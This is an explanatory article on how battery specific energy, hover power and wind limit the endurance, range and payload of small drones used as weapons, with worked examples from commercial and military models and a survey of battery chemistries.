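# Battery and endurance limits on small autonomous drones as weapons

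## Small drones, stored energy and threat models

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. The French Senate (2026) applied the word to machines from 33 grams to more than 14.5 tonnes. Drones weighing between about a gram and about 10 kilograms run mostly on batteries. For years armed forces used these small drones mainly for observation. In Ukraine they have become weapons, and *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, attributes about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties to tactical drones.

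Software has taken over much of the pilot's work. It can hold a drone steady, follow a route and pick out a person in a camera image. What, then, still limits the harm a drone can do?

Some writers expect cheap autonomous drones to become weapons of mass destruction. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that few barriers to this remain, though he grants that energy is the main limit on the smallest types. Others think physical and practical limits rule such attacks out, or at least keep them small. Pilch, Altmann and Suter (2021), three physicists at TU Dortmund University, concluded in *Survey of the Status of Small Armed and Unarmed Uninhabited Aircraft* that small payloads, low speed, and short endurance and range would limit these aircraft's military capabilities, though they allowed that cheap aircraft swarming in large numbers could still be formidable.

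### Kinds of small drone

Drones have no standard classification. Pilch and colleagues sort them by size, with thresholds at 2 metres and 20 centimetres, because aircraft below those sizes typically have much less endurance, range and payload. Mass and means of lift are more useful for questions about energy. A fixed-wing drone must move forward to generate lift, so it cannot hover, but it usually flies longer and further than a rotor aircraft of similar mass. A multirotor (a drone held up by several rotors and no wing) can hover and take off from almost anywhere, but it needs a lot of power throughout the flight.

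The lightest drones flap their wings like insects and are still laboratory machines. In *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot via Integrated Onboard Sensing*, Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues (2026) flew a 1.29-gram robot that carried its own sensors and processor but drew its power from outside. They estimate that batteries and power electronics would add 1 to 1.5 grams, about the weight of the robot itself. *An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system* describes a 984-milligram vehicle that carries a 350-milligram battery and stayed in the air for a little over four minutes.

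Palm-sized drones are sold commercially. Bitcraze's *Crazyflie 2.1 Brushless*, a quadcopter for research laboratories, has a flight time of 10 minutes and a maximum recommended payload of 40 grams. A listing by the retailer TinyTronics, *Bitcraze Crazyflie 2.1 Brushless Drone*, gives its weight as 37 grams. The drone almost certainly cannot fly for 10 minutes with a full load, which would more than double its total weight on the same battery.

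Teledyne FLIR's *Black Hornet 4 PRS*, a tiny military helicopter for reconnaissance, weighs 70 grams and flies for more than 30 minutes. Its cameras are its payload. The previous model weighed 32 grams, according to Shephard Media's *Black Hornet 4 nano-UAS described as the previous version ‘on steroids’* (2023), and the biggest improvements in the heavier one were in sensing and processing. (Choussat's example of a modern 30-gram drone fits the older model.)

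Camera quadcopters weigh up to about a kilogram and have little lift to spare. The United Nations' *Mavic 3 Enterprise* (2025), slides for a pilots' course, lists the drone's weight as 915 grams and its maximum take-off weight as 1,050 grams, which leaves 135 grams for anything else. A bigger battery uses up the same margin. DJI, the Chinese maker of both models, sells a battery for its smaller Mini 4 Pro that raises the flight time from 34 to 45 minutes, but tells owners not to mount any additional payload while using it.

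The pilot of an FPV (first-person view) drone wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. In Ukraine, FPV drones are usually single-use attack quadcopters. Choussat gives a typical flight time of about 15 minutes and a typical payload of about a kilogram. Workshops build FPV drones in many sizes, so there is no standard take-off mass, but a loaded one weighs a few kilograms.

Small military fixed-wing drones are heavier still. The Polish firm WB Group makes a fixed-wing attack drone, the Warmate, and a rotor version, the Warmate V. In the 2021 survey, the Warmate weighs 5.3 kilograms and flies for 50 minutes, while the Warmate V weighs 7 kilograms, carries a slightly heavier load and flies for 30 minutes.

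| Class | Example | Mass | Endurance | Payload | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect-sized | Laboratory flapping-wing vehicle | 0.98 g | just over 4 min | none reported | *An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system* |
| Palm-sized | Crazyflie 2.1 Brushless | 37 g | 10 min | up to 40 g | Bitcraze, TinyTronics |
| Palm-sized | Black Hornet 4 | 70 g | over 30 min | built-in cameras | Teledyne FLIR |
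| Camera quadcopter | Mavic 3 Enterprise | 915 g | 45 min | 135 g | United Nations |
| FPV drone | No standard build | a few kg, loaded | about 15 min | about 1 kg | Choussat (endurance, payload) |
| Small fixed-wing | Warmate | 5.3 kg | 50 min | up to 1.4 kg | Pilch and colleagues |

Most of these are makers' figures, and makers measure in still air. The survey gives some idea of how typical the last row is. It covers 129 types, excluding hobby multicopters, and most of them weigh 2 to 10 kilograms, fly for tens of minutes and have ranges of 5 to 40 kilometres. Among the ten armed types whose makers stated both warhead mass and take-off mass, the warhead made up 11 to 31 per cent of take-off mass, averaging 19 per cent.

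### Watts, watt-hours and the weight of a battery

Power is the rate at which a drone uses energy, and its unit is the watt. A watt-hour (Wh) is an amount of energy: what a one-watt device uses in an hour. Endurance, the time a drone can stay up on one charge, follows from dividing one by the other:

endurance (hours) = battery energy (Wh) ÷ average power (W)

According to DJI, its Mavic 4 Pro, a current camera quadcopter, weighs 1,063 grams at take-off, carries a 95.3 watt-hour battery and can hover for 45 minutes. Hovering therefore draws about 127 watts, roughly the power of two incandescent light bulbs.

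The battery weighs 332 grams. Dividing its energy by its mass gives a specific energy of 287 watt-hours per kilogram. People often call this quantity energy density, but strictly that term means energy per unit of volume, in watt-hours per litre. A drone has to lift every gram of its battery, so specific energy is usually the number that decides how long it flies. (The next figure to ask for is the battery mass fraction, the battery's share of the whole aircraft, which here is 31 per cent.)

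The Neo 2, a palm-sized consumer drone, is similar to the larger drone in both energy per kilogram of battery and the battery's share of total mass. By DJI's figures, it weighs 151 grams, including a 46-gram battery that stores 11.5 watt-hours. That is 250 watt-hours per kilogram and a mass fraction of 30 per cent. Yet it hovers for only 18 minutes. It draws about 38 watts, twice as much per kilogram of aircraft as the larger drone, mainly because small rotors have to push air down faster to hold up a given weight.

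Petrol holds about 12,000 watt-hours per kilogram, a standard textbook value and some 40 times as much as the Mavic's battery. In practice the advantage is still about tenfold, because a small petrol engine turns perhaps a fifth of that energy into useful work, while an electric motor and its electronics deliver around four fifths of what the battery supplies. A petrol aircraft also gets lighter as it burns fuel, whereas a battery's weight stays the same as it drains.

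Small drones mostly use batteries because engines scale down badly and are noisy, and because a multirotor needs to change the speed of each rotor many times a second, which electric motors do easily. In the Dortmund survey, 89 per cent of types were electric. Only eleven types could run on a combustion engine, and the lightest of those weighed 2.5 kilograms.

A drone's endurance (flight time) and range (distance) peak at different speeds. The Mavic 4 Pro flies longest at 32.4 kilometres an hour, staying up for 51 minutes and covering about 28 kilometres. At 54 kilometres an hour it lasts only about 46 minutes but covers 41 kilometres. It can therefore reach a point 41 kilometres away if its owner is willing to lose it, but at most about 20 kilometres away if it must return. These figures assume still air and a flight that ends in a forced landing with an empty battery. A steady headwind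 of 5 metres per second would cut the 41 kilometres to about 27.

Small drones often reach the limit of their radio link before their batteries run out. DJI rates the Mavic 4 Pro's link at up to 30 kilometres in open country under American transmission rules and 15 under European ones, but at 1.5 to 6 kilometres amid the interference of a city. A published range may therefore be the limit of the radio link rather than the battery. The survey lists the Warmate TL, another of WB Group's winged drones, with 40 minutes of endurance and a cruising speed of 75 kilometres an hour, enough to fly 50 kilometres, but gives its range as 10. The data link is the most likely explanation. One Ukrainian operator told Molloy that a standard Mavic managed 3 kilometres, but that his unit, with better radio equipment, flew 15 out and 15 back with luck and no jamming. The battery already held enough energy for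 the longer trip, so the standard radio had been the limit.

Software that flies a drone without a pilot removes the limit set by the radio link but does not change the limit set by the battery.

### Who flies and who chooses

"Autonomous" can describe a drone that holds its own altitude or one that decides whom to kill, so it helps to distinguish three arrangements.

Under **remote piloting**, a person controls the drone throughout, by radio or through a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind it. The autopilot may handle tasks such as keeping the aircraft level or following a line of map points, but a person decides where it goes and what it attacks. The link is the weak point, and jamming (radio noise that drowns out the signal) can cut the drone off from its pilot or from satellite navigation.

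**Terminal guidance** covers only the last part of the flight. A person picks the target, and onboard software then steers the drone to it even if the link drops. Molloy describes this as one of the upgrades forces in Ukraine adopted in response to jamming. Choussat, who is not sceptical about autonomy, agrees that people still pilot most FPV drones there and hand only the final leg to software.

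A drone is a **fully autonomous weapon** if it selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. There is little evidence that such weapons have been used. Small Wars Journal (2026) discussed a reported Ukrainian test in which drones had full authority to select, strike and kill. The journal noted that flying without a constant live link has become fairly common in Ukraine, so the new element was letting the drones choose their targets. The claim comes from a drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. An earlier article in Small Wars Journal (2026) called the test a one-off and reported that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

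Pilch and colleagues found that manufacturers advertised "autonomous targeting" for a few types of armed drone, but could not establish how much the software decided. A good record in terminal guidance is evidence that software can keep tracking a target that a person has selected. Finding a target unaided is harder and takes flying time, which the battery limits.

### What a threat model has to contain

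A threat model states who might attack, with what means, against what, and under what limits. The term comes from computer security, where engineers found that they could not say whether a system was secure without specifying the attacker. Whether small drones could cause mass casualties also depends on the attacker. That could be a state at war or a group of five people with a van, and a fact about one may be worthless as evidence about the other. By Molloy's figures, Ukraine's forces used an average of more than 200,000 FPV drones a month in 2025. This shows that an army with an industry behind it can use drones on that scale, but it is very weak evidence of what anyone else could do.

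Claims about drones need numbers for distance, time, payload and quantity, because the four trade against one another. Take the Mavic 4 Pro again, used for its ordinary purpose of filming. For a site at distance *d*, with cruising speed *v* and total endurance *T*, the time left on the spot is

*T* − *d*/*v* if the drone need not return, and *T* − 2*d*/*v* if it must.

At 54 kilometres an hour, *T* is about 46 minutes, and hovering takes nearly the same power as cruising at that speed. If the site is 10 kilometres away, the drone has about 23 minutes there before it must turn back; at 20 kilometres, it has about one minute. If the owner does not need the drone back, it can spend about 23 minutes at the 20-kilometre site. Extra payload shortens *T* and therefore all of these times.

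Launching more drones multiplies the threat, but losses reduce the gain. According to Choussat, 75 per cent of some drone types never reach their targets. At that rate, an attacker must launch an average of four drones, each with its own battery, for every one that arrives.

Without such numbers, a forecaster can easily combine the best features of several aircraft into a drone that nobody has built. The Black Hornet's half hour of flight, the Crazyflie's ability to lift its own weight, the Mavic's 41 kilometres and the FPV drone's kilogram of payload are all real, but they belong to four different aircraft. Whether anyone could build a drone that combines them depends on how much power flight takes and how much energy a battery can hold.

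## The power needed to stay in the air

A hovering drone has nothing to rest on, so it must keep pushing air downwards, which drains the battery even when the drone stays in one place.

### From moving air to hover power

Engineers use momentum theory, which William Rankine developed in 1865 for ships' propellers, to calculate the power a rotor needs to keep a drone in the air. The theory ignores the individual blades and treats the rotor as a thin disc that pushes air evenly through itself. The derivation below follows Embry-Riddle's *Helicopters*, a chapter in an open aviation textbook.

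The upward force on a rotor, its thrust, equals the mass of air it moves each second multiplied by the speed that air gains. A rotor can therefore produce the same thrust by moving a lot of air slowly or a little air quickly. Moving a lot of air slowly takes less energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. This is why helicopters have such large rotors.

In symbols, let *T* be the thrust, *A* the area of the disc, ρ the density of the air, *v* the speed of the air as it passes through the disc and *w* its final speed below. Each second a mass ρ*Av* passes through, so *T* = ρ*Avw*. The rotor does work at the rate *Tv*, and this must equal the kinetic energy the air gains each second, ½ρ*Avw*². Together the two equations give *w* = 2*v*: the air has half its final speed at the disc and gains the other half below it. It follows that

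*T* = 2ρ*Av*², so *v* = √(*T*/2ρ*A*), and ideal power = *Tv* = *T*^(3/2) / √(2ρ*A*)

In a hover, thrust equals weight, *mg*. A drone with *N* rotors of radius *r* has a total disc area of *N*π*r*². Real rotors also lose power to blade drag and uneven flow. The figure of merit, the ratio of ideal to actual hover power, accounts for these losses, and dividing by it gives the hover equation:

***P* = (*mg*)^(3/2) / (figure of merit × √(2ρπ*N*) × *r*)**

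Here *P* is the hover power in watts at the rotor shafts, *m* the drone's total mass in kilograms, *g* the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), ρ the air density (1.225 kilograms per cubic metre at sea level), *N* the number of rotors and *r* the radius of each in metres.

Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022), in *Range, Endurance, and Optimal Speed Estimates for Multicopters*, put the figure of merit of typical drone propellers between 0.5 and 0.7. According to Embry-Riddle, a good helicopter rotor reaches 0.65 to 0.75. Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza also tested 44 combinations of motor and propeller and took 75 per cent as a normal motor efficiency, so the battery has to supply about a third more than *P*.

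The DJI Mavic 3 is a 900-gram camera quadcopter with rotors 11.9 centimetres in radius. To hover, it must push nearly a kilogram of air through its rotors every second, at 4.5 metres per second. The ideal power for this is 40 watts, but the drone actually draws more than twice that from its battery.

### What extra weight costs

Hover power rises with total mass to the power 1.5, because a heavier drone needs more thrust and has to push the air faster to get it. If the battery is unchanged, endurance falls by the same factor. Doubling the mass multiplies hover power by 2.8 and cuts flight time to about 35 per cent of the original.

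Smaller loads also shorten flights. The Mavic 3 Enterprise can carry 135 grams before reaching its maximum take-off weight, and that load would cut a 45-minute flight to about 37 minutes. The 37-gram Crazyflie, which flies for 10 minutes unladen, would last a little over 3 minutes with its maximum recommended payload of 40 grams. Both estimates assume that the motors and rotors stay equally efficient under load.

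In *Staging energy sources to extend flight time of a multirotor UAV* (2020), Jain, Tang and colleagues tested the relationship in flight. Their quadcopter weighed 595 grams without its batteries and carried two 190-gram packs. The formula gave a hovering time of 19.1 minutes, and three flights averaged 19.16. They had set the formula's constants from flights of the same quadcopter, which weakens this evidence. In a better test, the quadcopter dropped its first pack after draining it and flew on with the second. With the same constants, the formula gave a total of 22.8 minutes, and the measured average was 22.80.

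Adding battery is a special case of adding weight, because it brings energy with it. Let φ be the battery mass fraction and *m*₀ the mass of everything else, including any payload. The total mass is then *m*₀/(1−φ) and the battery's mass φ*m*₀/(1−φ). Stored energy grows in proportion to battery mass, while hover power grows as total mass to the power 1.5. Dividing energy by power gives the flight time *t*:

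*t* ∝ [φ/(1−φ)] ÷ [1/(1−φ)]^(3/2) = φ√(1−φ)

At the peak the slope of this curve is zero:

√(1−φ) − φ/(2√(1−φ)) = 0, so 2(1−φ) = φ, and φ = 2/3

A drone flies longest when its battery makes up two thirds of its total mass. Beyond that, a bigger battery shortens the flight. Jain and Mueller (2019) derived this result in *Flying batteries* and pointed out that the best fraction depends on neither the battery's specific energy nor the propellers. A battery with higher specific energy still lengthens every flight.

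| Battery's share of total mass | Battery mass compared with the rest of the drone | Hovering time as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 times | 25% |
| 30% | 0.43 times | 65% |
| 50% | equal | 92% |
| 67% | 2 times | 100% |
| 80% | 4 times | 93% |

The curve flattens long before the peak, so designers have little reason to go near it. The Mavic 4 Pro, with 31 per cent of its weight in the battery, gets two thirds of the longest hovering time that any size of battery could give it. Reaching the peak would take a battery 4.4 times as heavy and would raise its hovering time from 45 minutes to about 67. The drone would also weigh twice as much, and the calculation assumes that the existing frame and motors could lift it. Stronger ones would add to *m*₀ and reduce the gain.

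A multirotor can exceed this limit only if it does not have to carry all its batteries for the whole flight. One way is to drop them as they empty. For a drone with two equal packs that together weigh twice as much as the rest of it, the formula of Jain and colleagues gives an endurance about 1.4 times the single-battery maximum. Jain and Mueller used smaller drones to fly fresh batteries up to a quadcopter, which hovered for 57 minutes, compared with 12 on its own battery. This was 2.2 times its theoretical limit, but it required a supply of charged batteries and people on the ground to change them.

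### Why shrinking a drone should help

According to the hover equation, a smaller drone of the same shape needs less ideal power per kilogram to stay in the air. Halving every length cuts the mass to an eighth but the area of the rotor discs only to a quarter. Each square metre of disc then supports half as much weight, so the air can move more slowly and ideal power per kilogram falls by 29 per cent.

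In general, power per kilogram is proportional to √*m*/*r*. In drones of the same shape, *r* grows as the cube root of *m*, so power per kilogram grows as *m*^(1/6). A drone with a thousandth of the mass would need about a third of the power per kilogram.

Real drones follow this scaling law only loosely, because manufacturers do not scale a single design up and down. The dimensions that Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza list for DJI's 15.5-kilogram Matrice 600 Pro imply an ideal hover power of 67 watts per kilogram, about 1.5 times the Mavic 3's 44, compared with 1.6 times under the scaling law. But the Skydio 2, which is slightly lighter than the Mavic 3, needs 57 watts per kilogram because its rotors are much smaller.

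The palm-sized Neo 2 departs even further from the law. It draws about 250 watts per kilogram, whereas a Mavic 4 Pro shrunk to the same weight would draw about 86. The Neo 2's rotors are probably small even for its weight, and its small motors and propellers probably waste more of the power than larger ones would.

Commercial propellers also shrink faster than the law assumes. *Bioinspired Soft Quadrotors Jointly Unlock Agility, Squeezability, and Collision Resilience* (2025) covers 105 motors, each with the propeller that gave it the most thrust. Propeller diameter grew as thrust to the power 0.40, while identical shapes would give an exponent of one third. With an exponent of 0.40, a thousandfold cut in mass would only halve the ideal power per kilogram.

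According to *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), the air's viscosity and the limits of small batteries cancel out even this smaller advantage in the tiniest drones.

### The Mavic 3, from watts to kilometres

Flying slowly forwards takes less power than hovering. A rotor moving forwards meets more fresh air each second, so it doesn't have to push each kilogram of air down as fast. The forward-flight equations in Embry-Riddle's chapter imply that the Mavic 3's rotors push air down at about 1.5 metres per second when the drone cruises at 13 metres per second, compared with 4.5 metres per second when it hovers. Drag increases the power needed, and at high speed this outweighs the saving.

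As a drone speeds up, the energy it uses per metre also falls at first and then rises. Patnaik, Michel and Lin (2025), in *Enhancing Multirotor Drone Efficiency*, attribute the initial fall mainly to the greater distance covered each second and partly to better airflow. At higher speeds, drag on the body, which grows with the square of speed, outweighs these savings.

Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza reduced these effects to two ratios. Across dozens of simulated multicopters, flying at the speed that gave the longest flight time took about 91 per cent of hover power, and flying at the speed that gave the longest distance took about 109 per cent. They applied the ratios to the Mavic 3, using a hover power of 73.5 watts. The Mavic 3's battery nominally stores 74 watt-hours, of which about 72 are usable at these rates of discharge.

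| Flight | Power at the rotors | Power from the battery | Time | Speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering | 73.5 W | 98 W | 44 min | 0 | 0 |
| For longest time | 67.2 W | 89.5 W | 48 min | 28 km/h | 23 km |
| For longest distance | 80.2 W | 107 W | 40 min | 47 km/h | 32 km |

DJI specifies 46 minutes and 30 kilometres. (One sentence in the paper gives the range as 48 kilometres against DJI's 46, apparently by repeating the figures for minutes. The paper's own calculation and table both give 32.)

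The close match is partly due to the choice of figure of merit. The paper gives 0.6, but a hover power of 73.5 watts corresponds to about 0.54. With 0.6, hover power would be 66 watts and the longest flight would last 54 minutes, 17 per cent above DJI's figure. Without rotor measurements, an estimate of this kind is accurate to within perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza tested the simulation behind the method more strictly by flying a 752-gram quadcopter in circles in a hall fitted with tracking cameras and comparing its power use with the simulated value. The typical error was 2.5 per cent. They had based the simulation's settings on test-stand measurements and had not tuned them to the flights.

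The simplified method estimated endurance to within 10 per cent of the manufacturer's specification for five of six drones, and its estimate for the Skydio 2 was 13 per cent too high. Its range estimates are less certain, because only three of the drones had a published figure and the estimate for the Mavic 2 was 24 kilometres against a specified 18.

These figures are for steady flight. *Nested Power Models for Multirotor Propulsion* (Franchi, Saini and colleagues, 2026) uses test-rig measurements to show that models based on rotor speed alone miss the power used to speed up the rotors and the extra heat this creates in the motors. A drone that manoeuvres hard or fights gusts will therefore have a shorter flight time than the steady-flight figures.

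### Wind

A drone's range is measured over the ground, so a headwind reduces its progress by the full speed of the wind while the battery drains as fast as before. The drone gets the most range by flying faster into a headwind, which uses more power but shortens the time spent in the wind, and by flying slower with a tailwind. *Real Time Local Wind Inference for Robust Autonomous Navigation* (2026) describes the same shift in the best speed for range.

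Under Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza's wind correction, a headwind of 5 metres per second reduces the Mavic 3's range from 32 kilometres to about 20. At 10 metres per second, a fresh breeze, the drone can fly about 11 kilometres if it raises its airspeed from its usual 47 kilometres an hour to 63, but less than 8 if it doesn't.

A tailwind on one leg of a return trip does not make up for a headwind on the other, because the drone spends far longer flying upwind. In still air the Mavic 3 could fly out about 16 kilometres and come back. With a steady wind of 10 metres per second along its route, it could fly out about 9 kilometres and come back.

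### A formula for range

The distance a drone can fly depends on how much energy it uses per metre. In level flight, that energy is the drag force divided by the efficiency with which the aircraft turns battery energy into forward push. Engineers usually express drag through the lift-to-drag ratio, the weight an aircraft supports divided by the drag it must overcome. Writing *E* for battery energy, *L*/*D* for the ratio and η for the efficiency,

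energy per metre = *mg* / (*L*/*D* × η)

Dividing *E* by this gives the range:

***R* = (*E*/*m*) × *k*/*g*, where *k* = *L*/*D* × η**

The quantity *E*/(*mg*) is the height to which the battery could lift the drone if no energy were wasted. The Mavic 3's usable 72 watt-hours could raise its 900 grams about 29 kilometres. It can fly 32 kilometres horizontally, so its *k* is about 1.1.

A multirotor has no wing, but its lift-to-drag ratio can be defined the same way if drag is taken as the power the rotors absorb divided by the drone's speed. The Mavic 3's rotors absorb 80 watts at its best speed for range, 13.1 metres per second, which is equivalent to a drag of 6.1 newtons. The drone weighs 8.8 newtons, so its lift-to-drag ratio is 1.4. Multiplying that by the motors' 75 per cent efficiency gives 1.1 again.

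Other multirotors have a similar *k*. DJI's figures for the Mavic 4 Pro imply 1.25. In *Mass Scaling Laws for Energy-Optimal Horizontal Multirotor Flight*, Patnaik, Michel and colleagues (2026) flew a quadcopter and an eight-rotor drone back and forth over an airfield. With total masses from 3.6 to 9 kilograms, and at the most efficient speeds the researchers could identify, the drones used 7.8 to 8.3 joules per metre for each kilogram, which makes *k* about 1.2.

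These measurements suggest that the simplified method's estimates may be wrong for large drones. Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza estimate that the Matrice 600 Pro has a range of 5.4 kilometres at 20 kilometres an hour, which implies a *k* of about 0.3. The eight-rotor drone in the later tests flew most efficiently at around 50 kilometres an hour, so the speed formula is probably inaccurate for drones this large. DJI published no range to compare with the estimate.

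Patnaik and colleagues also found that payload reduces range less than it reduces hovering time. If a drone becomes twice as heavy, every force on it must double. Aerodynamic forces grow with the square of speed, so the drone can keep the same tilt by flying 1.4 times as fast. It then uses 2.8 times the power but only twice the energy per metre. Doubling the mass therefore halves the range, while hovering time drops to 35 per cent of its original value.

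This holds only if the load adds little drag and the motors can reach the higher speed. In three of the eight weight settings they tested, the drone could not fly fast enough for them to find its most efficient speed.

In the ideal case, range keeps rising in proportion to the battery's share of total mass until the motors can no longer lift the drone or drive it fast enough, so the two-thirds rule for batteries does not apply to range either.

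For checking claims, it helps to split *E*/*m* into the battery's specific energy and the battery mass fraction:

range in kilometres ≈ 0.367 × specific energy (Wh/kg) × battery mass fraction × *k*

Suppose someone reports that a multirotor flew 60 kilometres in still air, with 30 per cent of its mass in batteries that store 250 watt-hours per kilogram. With *k* between 1.1 and 1.25, the formula gives 30 to 34 kilometres. The report could be true only if batteries made up about twice the stated share of the drone's mass, if they stored much more energy per kilogram than stated (the next section gives figures for different battery chemistries), or if *k* was much higher.

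The surest way to raise *k* is to add a wing. A wing moves through the air only as fast as the aircraft does, and supports the weight by turning a wide stream of air slightly downwards. Rotor blades must move at many times the aircraft's speed to produce the same lift, and the power lost to drag on them grows with the cube of their speed. A multirotor must also tilt its rotors to fly forward, and its body is rarely streamlined.

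Small winged aircraft commonly have a lift-to-drag ratio of around 10. If the motor and propeller together turn half the battery's energy into forward push, *k* is about 5, more than four times the Mavic 3's. The wing's mass, which could have been battery or payload, offsets some of that advantage, but what remains is large enough to explain why some builders in Ukraine have put wings on FPV drones.

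An aircraft that gets its lift only from a wing cannot stop in mid-air, and one with both a wing and lift rotors must carry the extra weight. The QuadPlane in *Energy Optimal Traversal Between Hover Waypoints for Lift+Cruise Electric Powered Aircraft* (2024) uses its rotors for lift at low speed, its wing at high speed, and a hybrid of the two in between. When it hovers, it needs the full power given by the hover equation, and the wing adds weight without providing lift.

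## What drone batteries can deliver

Specific energy is the only term in the range formula that a drone's designer has to buy. In 2026, battery makers' figures for it range from about 150 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. The low figures are mostly for complete packs that anyone can order, and the high ones are mostly for single cells under gentle conditions.

A cell is one sealed unit that delivers about 3.6 volts. A pack joins several cells with wiring, a casing and often electronics, which add weight but store no energy. Dan Energy, a German manufacturer, advertises a drone pack at 260 watt-hours per kilogram, but its listed capacity of 108 watt-hours and weight of 0.5 kilograms work out to 216 watt-hours per kilogram. The higher figure is probably for the cells alone.

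Batteries also differ in how fast they can release their energy. Engineers express this as a C-rate. A rate of 1C empties a full battery in an hour, and 6C empties it in ten minutes. For a drone that flies until its battery is empty, the average rate is 60 divided by the flight time in minutes. The Mavic 4 Pro, which hovers for 45 minutes, averages 1.3C. An FPV drone with a 15-minute flight averages 4C and needs much more when it climbs or accelerates.

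### Four kinds of battery

Hobby and FPV drones have long used **lithium-polymer packs**, soft pouches that give up some energy storage in return for high power. First Quadcopter, a review site, compared one with a pack of cylindrical cells from the same brand. Each stored 133 watt-hours. The lithium-polymer pack weighed 865 grams and cost $79.99, which makes 154 watt-hours per kilogram at $0.60 per watt-hour. The cylindrical pack weighed 608 grams and cost $119.99, or 219 watt-hours per kilogram at $0.90. (The site prints $1.11, having divided the wrong way round.)

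Some newer lithium-polymer packs store more energy. The figures in Herewin's *100C 6S1P 23.1V 10500mAh FPV Battery* work out to 231 watt-hours per kilogram, and the pack is rated for at least 100 charging cycles. The "100C" discharge rating is less trustworthy. It implies a current of 1,050 amps, which would empty the pack in 36 seconds, so it can only describe a short burst.

**Cylindrical lithium-ion cells** look like oversized AA batteries and also power laptops and tools. Molicel's *Product Data Sheet Model INR-21700-P50B* describes a leading high-power type that stores 18 watt-hours. It weighs 70 grams and costs €6.25, or €4.69 each for orders of a hundred, according to the retailer NKON's *Molicel INR21700-P50B 5000mAh*. Another retailer's page, *Molicel 21700 P50B 5000mAh* from KiwiQuads, lists a life of up to 1,400 cycles and a maximum current of 60 amps, or 12C, but only until the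 cell reaches 80°C. The 35C rating of First Quadcopter's cylindrical pack is therefore hard to believe.

Cells designed to store more energy release it more slowly. E-One Moli Energy's *Cell Specifications of INR-21700-M65A* lists 301 to 322 watt-hours per kilogram, measured over a discharge of about five hours. Newer designs may weaken this trade-off. In *NewBeeDrone 6S 3000mAh Tabless 18650 Li-ion Battery (Nitro Nectar Gold)*, Liang describes "tabless" cells that are supposed to match ordinary lithium-ion cells in energy and come close to lithium-polymer in power. He ranks one type among the best he has tested. Molicel has claimed 340 watt-hours per kilogram at a continuous 30C discharge for a cell it unveiled in 2026, according to AutoTechInsight's *Molicel unveils INR-21700-P70X battery cell for hybrid powertrains*.

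**Silicon-anode cells** use silicon instead of the usual graphite in the anode, the electrode that holds lithium while the battery is charged. Graphite can theoretically hold 372 milliamp-hours per gram and silicon about 3,600, according to Electronic Design's *This New Lithium Cell Tech May Put SpaceX Out of Business*. The rest of the cell weighs as much as before, so the gain for the whole cell is far smaller. Silicon also swells by around 300 per cent as it absorbs lithium, which cracks the electrode and shortens the cell's life.

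Amprius' *Product Portfolio* (2026), the catalogue of a Californian manufacturer, lists cells whose discharge limits fall as their energy per kilogram rises. One cell offers 365 watt-hours per kilogram at 10C for 200 cycles, and another offers 390 at 6C for 400 to 500 cycles. The cells with 450 watt-hours per kilogram cannot exceed 1C continuously and last 125 to 150 cycles. An aircraft limited to 1C must draw so little power that a full charge lasts at least an hour, which is practical for winged aircraft but for very few multirotors. These cells also need an external clamp, which adds weight to the pack.

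In an April 2025 press release, Amprius described a 450 watt-hour cell as "now entering production". A year later, its data sheets for such cells were still marked preliminary, and one had the words "testing in progress" in place of graphs. The company has since announced a 500 watt-hour cell, again rated at 1C, and said it expected sales to start in the last quarter of 2026.

**Lithium-metal cells** replace the graphite with metallic lithium. The metal is very light for the charge it holds, but it reacts with the liquid in the cell and tends to grow needles that can cause short circuits. In April 2026 the Arizona company Sion Power announced two such cells for military drones, Strike and Echo. DroneLife's *Sion Power Launches Two High Energy Density Batteries for Military Drones* (2026) reported that both exceeded 500 watt-hours per kilogram.

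Sion Power's *Licerion® Primary Battery Platform for Defense UAVs* lists a slightly lower figure, 491 watt-hours per kilogram, for Strike, the cell the company now ships. Strike weighs 162 grams and has a continuous rate of 6C. An older table, in Sion Power's *Licerion® Strike*, lists two versions at 473 and 500 watt-hours per kilogram. The capacity, voltage and weight given for the second version work out to 600, so at least one of its entries is wrong. Echo is due in 2027.

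| Battery | Specific energy (Wh/kg) | Continuous discharge | Cycle life | Price per Wh | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium-polymer pack | 154 | 45C advertised | not given | $0.60 | First Quadcopter |
| Lithium-polymer pack, newer | 231 | 100C advertised | at least 100 | not given | Herewin |
| Pack of cylindrical cells | 219 | 35C advertised | not given | $0.90 | First Quadcopter |
| Cylindrical cell, high power | 257 to 265 | 12C, up to 80°C | up to 1,400 | €0.26 to €0.35 | KiwiQuads, NKON |
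| Silicon-anode cell, high power | 365 | 10C | 200 | not given | Amprius |
| Silicon-anode cell, high energy | 450 | 1C | 125 to 150 | not given | Amprius |
| Lithium-metal cell (Strike) | 491 | 6C | one, or a few | not given | Sion Power |

Cycle life depends on how hard the tester charges and discharges the cell, so the cycle figures are only roughly comparable. Sion Power's *The Standard in Lithium-Metal Batteries* calls Strike a primary cell for a single discharge, while the newer product page says it supports "limited recharging". Cycle life matters much less for a weapon, and either version would be enough for a drone that flies once. A civilian operator who flies every day would need a new battery each week, if not each flight.

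Some lithium-metal cells are rechargeable. Montavista (2025), a Chinese company, claims more than 1,280 cycles for one that stores 400 watt-hours per kilogram. Sion Power advertises up to 433 watt-hours per kilogram for its cells, which are in pilot production, but the weights and capacities it lists for two samples work out to only 319 and 395. The company has also reported more than 2,500 cycles from a research cell for electric cars, but that result does not show how long a drone cell would last.

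### Sion Power's flight test

The company ran the published flight test of Strike itself, and no independent test of the cell appears to be public. In the company's test, one Strike pack replaced two conventional packs on the Astro Max, a commercial quadcopter. Flight time rose from 33 to 60 minutes, and from 19 to 37 minutes with a 2-kilogram payload.

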